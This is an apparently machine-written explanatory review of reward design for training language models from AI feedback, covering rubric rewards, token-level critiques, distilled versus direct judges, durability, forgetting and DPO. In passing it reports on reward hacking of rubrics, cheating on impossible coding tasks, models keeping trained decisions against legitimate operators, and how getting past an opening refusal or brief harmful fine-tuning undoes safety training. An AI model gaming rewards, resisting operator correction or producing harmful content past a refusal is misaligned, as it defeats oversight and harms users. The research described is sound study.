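With a rubric, the developer decides what to reward before the performer answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

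$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the chest question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs of heart trouble | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids presenting reflux as certain | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
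| States that the antacid dose is disputed | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests smaller meals | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

The dispute over the dose now has its own line, and a developer can see why an answer lost reward. But the two answers tie, although only Answer B warns about the heart. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this *compensation*, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. As one alternative, it describes grouping criteria so that an answer earns the group's reward only by meeting all of them.

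How a formula handles penalties also affects what the performer can learn. The same paper describes a common version in which faults have negative weights, only the positive weights count in the denominator, and any total below zero becomes zero. Suppose presenting reflux as certain has a weight of −0.9, and two answers do this. One's only useful advice is to eat smaller meals, and the other offers nothing useful. Both get zero, so the performer can't learn that the first is slightly better. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on how performers exploit rubrics, prevents this by giving credit for every fault that an answer avoids. This amounts to the positive wording that Gunjal and colleagues used for pitfalls.

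Weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion affects the reward when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. Suppose it usually gives 0.9 for listing the heart signs and 0.1 for omitting them, but 0.6 for admitting doubt about the dose and 0.5 for hiding it. Even with equal weights, listing the heart signs then adds eight times as much to the reward as admitting doubt. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that such imbalances arise even when the judge correctly separates good answers from bad on every criterion.

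Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, at the cost of hiding how much each criterion counted. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with this and other rewards, then tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
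|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0 |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9 |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. The best result needed both a reference and a rubric, so some of the rubric's advantage comes from information in the reference. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, and HealthBench grades answers against a rubric, which favours performers trained on one. The method also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, where the judge's preferences matter much less, by up to 7% in relative terms.

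A rubric covers only the faults its author expected. If the rubric omits the dose, an answer loses no points for sounding certain about it, though a critic reading the answer could still notice the problem. Generic criteria such as "the response contains correct information" miss even more faults, and in these experiments a fixed list of such criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

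### Rewards for parts of an answer

The number can also apply to particular words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o critique each answer and then quote the phrases that its critique praised or blamed. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a praised phrase gets a reward of +1, every token in a blamed phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce both the critique and the list of phrases, and used it as the reward model. The basic update is

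$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\delta_t$ is its reward. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that raises the token's probability fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. In practice Wang and colleagues used PPO, which also passes some of the blame back to earlier tokens. At a typical setting it fades by 5% per token, so a token twenty places before the fault gets about 36% of it.

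In the antacid answer, the words that give the dose would get −1 and the sensible advice around them +1, instead of sharing one score. In one of the paper's programming examples, the scalar model gave a faulty program −2, and several updates failed to fix it. Text2Grad's reward model marked the faulty loop and generated feedback that the code had to try joining two strings in both orders. The revised program passed every test.

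The table compares the results on three tasks. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches one written by a person. "Reflection" is prompt-level feedback, given to a performer that had first learned to summarise from examples.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs that pass (%) | AlpacaEval, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
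| Reflection | 0.225 | – | – |
| PPO with a scalar reward | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad did best on all three, and on summaries both kinds of trained reward beat reflection. That result favours training, but it covers one task and one measure of similarity, and it doesn't test how long the improvement lasts. The fourth row is more informative about critiques, because it shows that when GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgement, the trained performer wrote worse programs than the untrained one. Marking phrases helps only if the marks are accurate, and writing the critique first seems to make them accurate.

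The reward model is still inaccurate on open-ended answers. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions, GPT-4o had flagged only 46% of the tokens that the reward model flagged as faulty, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had flagged. For programs, those figures were 84% and 71%. Medical advice is probably closer to the general questions than to programs.

When an answer leaves out a warning, there are no words to mark. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as at fault are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", presumably because they take up space that should have gone to the fear. For the chest answer, this method could lower the probability of the overconfident dose, but it has no direct way to encourage mentioning the signs of heart trouble. It also doesn't pass on the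 word "disputed" to the performer, which has to find a better way to write about the dose by itself.

### Is a separate reward model needed?

Gunjal and colleagues used a direct judge reward, in which a judge applied each rubric during training, so they never trained a reward model. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the performer directly on the comparisons and need no reward.

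Lee and colleagues compared a direct judge reward with a *distilled* reward model, one trained on a teacher's past judgements. For the direct version, they asked a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the model gives a 50% chance to a rating of 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 4, the score is 5.9. Two answers whose most likely rating is 6 can therefore have different scores, and the performer can learn from that difference. The researchers then rescaled the score to run from −1 to 1.

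A distilled reward model is often cheaper to run because the developer pays for the large teacher only while it labels the training pairs, and a small model does the scoring after that. With direct scoring, the teacher has to judge every answer the performer tries. For 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, as in the medical experiments, that is 320,000 judgements per pass through the questions, or between 2.2 and 6.4 million if the judge checks 7 to 20 criteria separately. But direct scoring needs no labelled pairs or reward-model training, so it can be cheaper for a short run. A generative reward model also loses much of its cost advantage if it writes 32 critiques for every score.

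Distilled reward models can also become stale, because they normally learn from answers that the performer gave before reinforcement learning began. As the performer changes, its answers look less like those examples. A prompted teacher doesn't depend on a fixed set of old answers, although it can still misjudge new ones.

When the same small model was the teacher in both versions, people preferred the directly trained performer's summaries 60% of the time. The performer trained on the small model's direct scores also beat the starting performer in 74% of comparisons, while the one trained with a reward model distilled from a much larger teacher beat it in 71%. Lee and colleagues didn't compare those two performers with each other, so the difference may be chance. The 60% result is good evidence that distillation loses something, at least for summaries.

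In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on moral questions. They first fine-tuned the performer, Flan-T5-XL, on 3,000 examples from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios with human labels. For the distilled version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the better of two moral justifications, and the researchers used its choices to train a 410-million-parameter reward model for each ethical framework. For the direct version, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored the performer's justifications. The table shows the percentage of the performer's moral verdicts that matched the human labels.

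| Framework | Original model | Distilled reward model | Direct judge reward | Fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality | 51.99 | 52.34 | 51.31 | 62.73 |
| Virtue ethics | 55.46 | 56.40 | 56.56 | 78.61 |
| Utilitarianism | 33.27 | 32.24 | 33.55 | 96.93 |
| Deontology (duties) | 51.24 | 51.92 | 51.38 | 48.50 |
| Justice | 57.94 | 59.45 | 56.96 | 61.45 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning left the performer within about 1.5 points of the original model. Except in deontology, they lost most or all of what fine-tuning had gained. The 96.93% is misleading because the order of the options in the utilitarian data revealed the answer, but the pattern holds without that score. The distilled version scored higher on three frameworks and the direct version on two, by small margins except in justice.

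Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues think the rewards were too demanding for this performer, since even good answers scored only 0.0 to 0.3. Low scores alone shouldn't cause this problem, because PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward. A narrow range of scores could cause it if the KL penalty or random noise outweighed the small differences between answers' scores.

The reward models are another possible explanation. The paper reports that they ranked 93.75% of the justice pairs and 71.10% of the virtue pairs correctly, but these are the rates at which they preferred the justification labelled as worse. The researchers counted those choices as correct, arguing that the preferred justifications were more detailed. By the original labels, the justice model was right 6.25% of the time. The common-sense model ranked 85.66% of its pairs as intended, but every test pair contained one justification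 from Gemini and one from Llama 2, so it could have scored well by recognising Gemini's style.

The study doesn't show which route is better, because it used different teachers for the two and the performer learned nothing useful from either reward. It shows, however, that a reward model can rank test pairs well and still fail to train a performer.

Whether a trained reward model is more accurate than a prompted judge depends on what it learns from. Yu and colleagues' scalar model beat the prompted judge built on the same Llama by 2.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues also found that trained verifiers did better than prompted ones. Both learned from information the prompted judges lacked, either known preferences or solutions known to be right or wrong. A reward model trained only on a teacher's verdicts doesn't have this extra information, though it may smooth out some of the teacher's random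 errors. Distilling a teacher mainly saves money on long training runs, and a developer who wants a better judge than the teacher needs labels from another source.

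## Does a learned reward change the performer more, and for longer, than prompting?

Building a reward model takes far more work than writing a prompt. A developer could justify that work if training on the model's scores changed the performer more than prompting does, or for longer. The most direct comparison measures only the size of the change, and most of the evidence on how long changes last comes from other kinds of training.

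### How much the performer changes

Ye and Benton compared a learned reward with prompting, using a strong model as the teacher and a weaker one as the performer. In one task, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued and scored them from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher. The reward model in each task started as a copy of the performer, so at first it was a much weaker judge than the teacher.

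To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained each performer directly on the teacher's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but the teacher had to mark on the order of 100,000 outputs. They then rated every other method by its *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}}-S_{\text{start}}}$$

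Here $S_{\text{start}}$ is the teacher's average score for the untrained performer, $S_{\text{direct}}$ is the average after direct training, and $S_{\text{method}}$ is the average after the method being tested. A method that raised the story score by 19.5 points would recover 50% of the gain from direct training.

Their main method is a loop:

1. The teacher critiques and scores a sample of the performer's current outputs.
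2. The researchers use the critiques to improve the reward model, either by fine-tuning it or by rewriting its grading prompt.
3. They train the performer with GRPO on the reward model's scores.
4. They stop when over-optimisation sets in, meaning that the teacher's score starts to fall although the performer is still training towards a higher reward-model score. They then go back to step 1 with the performer's new outputs.

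To find the stopping point with prompted reward models, the researchers sent the teacher about 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. Fine-tuned reward models held up better, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the performer's prompt | 0% | 25% |
| Training on an untrained, prompted reward model | 8% | 39% |
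| Training on a reward model with a rubric in its prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Training on a reward model fine-tuned on full critiques | about 80% to 100% | 100% |
| Training on a reward model fine-tuned on scores alone | over-optimised within 200 steps | – |

For stories, rewriting the prompt gained nothing, while the fine-tuned reward models gained between 31 and 39 points. For plans, rewriting the prompt gained about 4.5 points, using the reward model before fine-tuning gained 7, and using it after fine-tuning gained 18. Changing the performer's weights therefore isn't enough by itself, since most of the advantage over prompting appeared only once the reward model had learned from the teacher's critiques.

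The methods received different amounts of feedback. The prompt optimiser had feedback on hundreds to thousands of outputs. The reward model that recovered the whole gap for stories started with 20,000 critiques and received 10,000 more per round. But a smaller version, with 3,000 critiques to start and 1,500 per round, still recovered about 80% for stories, and the same amount of feedback was enough to recover the whole gap for plans. The rubric method used about 3,000 critiques in total on stories and recovered 35%, while the prompt recovered none. So the amount of feedback probably explains some, but not most, of the difference between prompting and training. The result could be different with only a few hundred critiques, since fine-tuning on a small sample made the Qwen reward model agree with the teacher less than before.

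The score-only reward model failed early in every round, although it had learned from as many outputs as the largest version. Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the written feedback without the scores. It worked as well as one trained on both, recovering about 80% of the gap for stories. A reward model seems to learn most of what it needs from the teacher's written feedback, including how to score.

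These results seem to contradict those of Agrawal and colleagues, whose prompt optimiser GEPA beat GRPO on five tasks out of six. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which reviews several such comparisons, concludes that the better method depends on the task and that they can't be ranked from a single setting. The results probably differ partly because GRPO had far fewer attempts in the GEPA experiments and its rewards carried none of the written feedback, while Ye and Benton's reward model had learned from the critiques. The quality of a story probably also depends on many small habits that are hard to put into an instruction. Admitting doubt is easier to describe, so a prompt might do relatively well on the chest-pain question.

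Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. They used a model in place of the human expert, and real experts may be less consistent. The same model wrote the critiques and graded the final outputs, so the percentages measure how far the performer moved towards that model's preferences, which other readers might not share. Neither task measures honesty or safety. The only test of durability was that the trained performers worked without seeing any critiques.

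### Five tests of durability

A researcher can test durability in five ways, each removing or changing something the new behaviour may depend on. The table shows each test for a performer that has learned to admit doubt about chest pain.

| Test | Example | Training behind the best evidence | Reward learned from a teacher's critiques? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback absent | Nothing in the prompt mentions doubt | Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Yes |
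| Long conversation | The question comes after twenty others | Mostly fine-tuning and preference optimisation | No |
| Unfamiliar task | The user asks about tax law | Reinforcement learning on written criteria | No, but similar |
| Opposing prompt | The user insists on a straight answer | Reinforcement learning on written criteria, and general safety training | No, but similar |
| Later fine-tuning | The developer trains the performer to write code | Reinforcement learning on criteria or scores, and supervised fine-tuning | No, but similar |

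"Similar" means that reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour using criteria or safety scores instead of a reward model trained on a teacher's critiques. The conclusions in the last four rows are therefore reasonable guesses about what a reward learned from a teacher would do, though some are better guesses than others.

### Without the feedback, and in long conversations

Ye and Benton's trained performers received only a story topic or a research proposal at test time, so all of their gains persisted without the critiques. The prompt-optimised performer would have lost its gain without its new prompt. This comparison favours training by design, but it gives no reason to prefer a reward model over other kinds of training, because supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers would have the same advantage.

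For long conversations, the best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. One of the faults was concealing uncertainty, as the reflux answer does. Each attempt had about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents mostly used fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model, so almost every method built its training data from the target model's own outputs.

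The researchers then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, hold conversations of one, three and five turns with each trained model, inventing situations that might bring out the fault. A judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. But the simulated students in the persona experiments by Leins and colleagues kept drifting over 28 turns, so a trained habit might also fade in conversations longer than five turns. Scoring the worst behaviour also makes fading hard to detect, because a longer conversation gives even a steady model more chances to fail.

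None of these studies compared a trained performer with a prompted one over the same long conversation. There is reason to expect the trained one to do better, because its new habit doesn't depend on attention to an instruction many turns back. But the user's recent messages can weaken a trained habit, just as they can weaken the effect of a system prompt.

### Unfamiliar tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far rewarded behaviour spreads. They had a language model write realistic conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as expressing uncertainty or staying open to correction. The conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law and business, and each came with rubric-like criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training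 data in a reinforcement learning run. A baseline model had the same amount of training on the ordinary data alone.

The trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, against 0.406 for the baseline. The more important test used 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, covering deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

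The researchers also trained a model in which the extra 5% was entirely about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On a test of whether a model cheats when a programming task is impossible, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general misalignment test could be due to chance. When the researchers instead removed all health and science conversations from the extra data, the model still improved on health evaluations, so the gains didn't come only from practising the tested subject.

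This is encouraging for the chest-pain performer, because it suggests that a habit learned on medical questions can carry over to tax law. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that their best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For concealed uncertainty, that benchmark covered a new subject, science. But variety in training seems to matter, because the result didn't generalise when the agents improved a model on only one benchmark.

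The effect of training also depends on which situations it covers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which later fine-tuning corrected models' broad misbehaviour only in situations that resembled a chat. A developer who collects critiques only of chat answers could run into the same limit when the performer works as an agent.

None of this shows that a reward works better than a prompt on unfamiliar tasks. A standing instruction to state uncertainty also applies to tax questions, without any training. The comparison would be more interesting for behaviour that is hard to describe, where a developer has many examples of good judgement but no short rule to cover them.

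### Prompts that push the other way

Safety training can look thorough and still depend on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied chat models trained to refuse harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. One of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was trained with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human comparisons. It began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also compared the probabilities that the chat model and its base model gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. These probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

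The opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest is harmful, because the base model has already learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting with a refusal rarely goes on to give the forbidden help. When the researchers made the base model begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, with no safety training. But when something got the trained models' answers past the opening refusal, their rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

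Qi and colleagues attribute this to the performer learning only from answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one. If it wrote such an opening once in 10,000 answers, a run of 24,000 answers would give it two or three chances to learn how to recover. A better teacher or a more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because neither can score answers the performer doesn't write.

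Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation have the same problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that both concentrate their changes on the early tokens. Given the start of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest well, so training has little error to correct in the later tokens.

In the chest-pain example, a performer might learn to open with "I can't be certain" and then recommend an exact dose as confidently as before. But to satisfy the teacher's critique, the answer must also include the signs of heart trouble, which an opening phrase can't supply. A reward that depends on the body of the answer should therefore change more than the opening. The problem is probably worst for refusals, where the first few words determine almost everything that follows.

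Training can also change later parts of an answer than it usually does. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, which changed its behaviour at later positions and often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from presenting preference pairs in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly the model avoids unsafe text averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard preference training.

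The OpenAI experiment is closer to training with a reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their trained model resisted prompts meant to steer it towards harmful behaviour better than a comparable baseline did, but still responded to prompts that steered it towards beneficial behaviour. They say further work is needed to find out which part of the training produced this resistance.

Resistance to prompting can also be a problem. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky", because models sometimes keep to a trained decision even when a legitimate operator instructs them otherwise. A developer wants this if the teacher was right. But if the teacher wrongly marked down every answer that named a dose, a hospital that needs exact doses may not be able to fully correct the performer with a system prompt.

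### Later fine-tuning

Developers rarely leave the performer's weights fixed for long. A developer who has taught it to admit doubt may next train it on mathematics or customer service. In the worst case, the new data are harmful. Qi and colleagues found that six small updates on a set of harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates had the most effect on the first few tokens of its answers, where the safety training had also made its changes.

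Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for its pre-training data and one for its much smaller alignment data. The same force stretches both, and the stiffness of each spring is the size of its dataset:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big)$$

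Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much further a disturbance, such as new fine-tuning, moves the model's behaviour from that dataset. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance moves the model 10,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pre-training data. The exact ratio depends on strong simplifying assumptions about the data, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the effect than for predicting its size.

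In one experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. They call this *rebound*. They also report *resistance*, meaning that models learn to move back towards their earlier behaviour more easily than away from it. Their evidence is that training loss was lower when models moved back. However, each direction used different text, so some of the difference may only reflect that one set was easier to predict.

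Thorough alignment can still be useful, even though Ji and colleagues find that more aligned models, meaning those that have moved further from their pre-trained behaviour, revert faster. Qi and colleagues recommend deeper alignment, but they mean training that reaches further into an answer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the new examples most likely to trigger the reversion are those with target answers far from what the aligned model would have said. A developer could therefore reduce the loss of alignment by choosing the later training data carefully.

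Ji and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead started with models that had learned safety through GRPO, using scores for safety and helpfulness, and then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics. The safety reward still fell as the models moved away from where they had started, so learning from a reward didn't make the safe behaviour permanent.

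Their larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, lost less than the smaller ones. Ji and colleagues found the opposite when they compared models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues later trained their models on data that contradicted the earlier training, whereas mathematics is unrelated to safety. A large model may be better at learning something unrelated without disturbing what it learned before, and also faster at learning the opposite from data that contradict it.

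Sabbaghi and colleagues also changed the reward objective so that the behaviour would last longer. Instead of the performer's current average reward, their version maximises the lowest average it could have after later training moves it by a limited KL divergence. This turns out to be the same as replacing the average reward for each question with

$$-\lambda\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

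where a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one performer always earns 0.8 on the chest question, and another earns 1.0 half the time and 0.6 otherwise. Their averages are the same. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the value the researchers used for safety, the steady performer still gets 0.80 but the uneven one gets about 0.71. The uneven performer already gives worse answers half the time, and a small shift in its weights could make them more common.

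The clearest figures come from a test on mathematics. Standard GRPO raised a model's accuracy on competition problems from 56.6% to 73.0%, but fine-tuning on programming then cut it to 42.3%, well below its original accuracy. With the modified objective, a model that also started at 73.0% fell only to 64.5% and learned just as much programming. The reward here was a check of the final answer, so the result shows what can happen to a reward-trained skill but doesn't measure how easily a model loses what it learned from a teacher's feedback. It does show that the choice of objective can greatly affect how well a skill lasts, even when two models score the same at the end of training.

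Jagadeesh and colleagues report a more hopeful result on behaviour. They fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which can make a model misbehave in other areas too. This lowered the scores of the model without their reinforcement learning by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 on three alignment evaluations. The model with it lost only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. But the comparison model had received less training overall, so some or all of the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewarded traits.

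How much later training changes a model's alignment also depends on the training method. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models that already had alignment training on mathematics or programming. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after, including truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers shifted them by only 1.53. The shifts from fine-tuning ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and about as many went up as down. Adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning reduced both the improvements and the damage. In a finer breakdown for two of the models, the strongest penalty reduced the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points.

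Later training can also weaken the effect of a prompt. The developer can use the same instruction again after any amount of training, but the model may not follow it as well. In experiments by Elcock and colleagues, fine-tuning one of the smaller models on mathematics lowered its score for following instructions by nearly 12 points.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training the performer to admit doubt may make it worse at something else, but several studies suggest that this side effect is smaller with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained small Qwen models on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left old abilities almost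 unchanged, while similar progress with supervised fine-tuning came with a substantial loss of old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same pattern across several datasets, model families and sizes.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each method changes the model. The KL divergence between the old and new model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence low because it trains on the performer's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answer may also teach the performer the teacher's vocabulary, sentence length and layout, which are unrelated to admitting doubt.

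The reward isn't essential to this effect. In the image experiment, where many different answers counted as correct, supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to what the model already did caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) disputes the size of the difference, arguing that earlier researchers had used settings that made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. On a tool-use task, the researchers chose a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, and trained on fewer examples at a time. The model gained 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. In another experiment, well-tuned supervised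 training matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. This directly contradicts *Retaining by Doing*, which reported that smaller learning rates reduce forgetting but can't reach the same performance. Both results fit the idea that forgetting depends on how far the model moves, since smaller updates also move it less. It is still disputed whether reinforcement learning keeps any advantage when both methods are well tuned.

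A reward learned from a teacher may move the performer a greater distance than in these experiments, most of which used tasks with a right answer. Ye and Benton trained their story writer with no KL penalty through several rounds of new critiques, and its scores changed by 39 points. If forgetting increases with distance, this training could have weakened some of the performer's other abilities or its earlier safety training, but they didn't measure either.

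## Can feedback be made permanent without a reward model?

A developer can train feedback into the performer's weights without a reward model. The performer can learn from answers it has revised after a critique, from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, or from a copy of itself that has read the critique. In several recent experiments, performers learned more from written critiques used this way than from pass-or-fail scores.

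### Learning from revised answers

Scheurer and colleagues developed fine-tuning on revisions in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). After reading a critique, the performer writes several revisions of its answer, and the developer picks the one that incorporates the most feedback. The developer then fine-tunes the performer to write that revision from the question alone, using the ordinary loss:

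$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{revision}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the revised answer and $N$ is its length in tokens.

The method works only if the performer can use a critique. In the 2022 experiments, models had to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Much smaller models can do this now.

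Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, found that training on revisions could also make a good model slightly worse. They used 1,317 existing critiques to train the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Before training, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 81.09% of the time. After fine-tuning on revisions, the rate was 79.31%. Xu and colleagues argue that a revision uses a critique only indirectly, because the performer never learns which words were at fault. Their own method compares how likely each word of the original answer is after the real critique and after false praise. Words that are much more likely after the critique are probably the faulty ones, and training makes them less likely. This method raised the rate to 90.73%.

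### Training on the teacher's preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the performer on the same comparisons that a developer would use to fit a reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

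The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one reward from the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the teacher prefers the careful answer about chest pain to the flat diagnosis. Training raises the probability of the careful answer from 1% to 4% and lowers that of the flat diagnosis from 20% to 10%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap between the implied rewards is 0.1 × (1.39 + 0.69), or about 0.21, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

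DPO removes the separate reward model, but the comparisons it trains on still leave out the teacher's reasons, so the performer can learn the wrong lesson, such as to write longer answers. Basic DPO also uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a reward model can score new answers from the performer.

Pairing each original answer with its revision can keep more of the critique, since the two should differ mainly where the teacher objected. When Xu and colleagues trained the chat model on such pairs, its rate rose from 81.09% to 83.22%. On a summarisation task, though, fine-tuning on the revisions alone worked better than using the pairs.

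### Letting the performer teach itself

A model usually answers better after reading a critique, and self-distillation makes use of this. The performer answers a question, and the teacher criticises the answer. A copy of the performer then reads the question and the critique and goes through the original answer word by word, without writing anything itself. At each position, the developer records the probability the copy gives to each possible next word, then trains the performer, which hasn't seen the critique, to match those probabilities. Papers often call the copy a self-teacher, but "informed copy" avoids confusion with the teacher model that wrote the critique.

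Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, write the objective as

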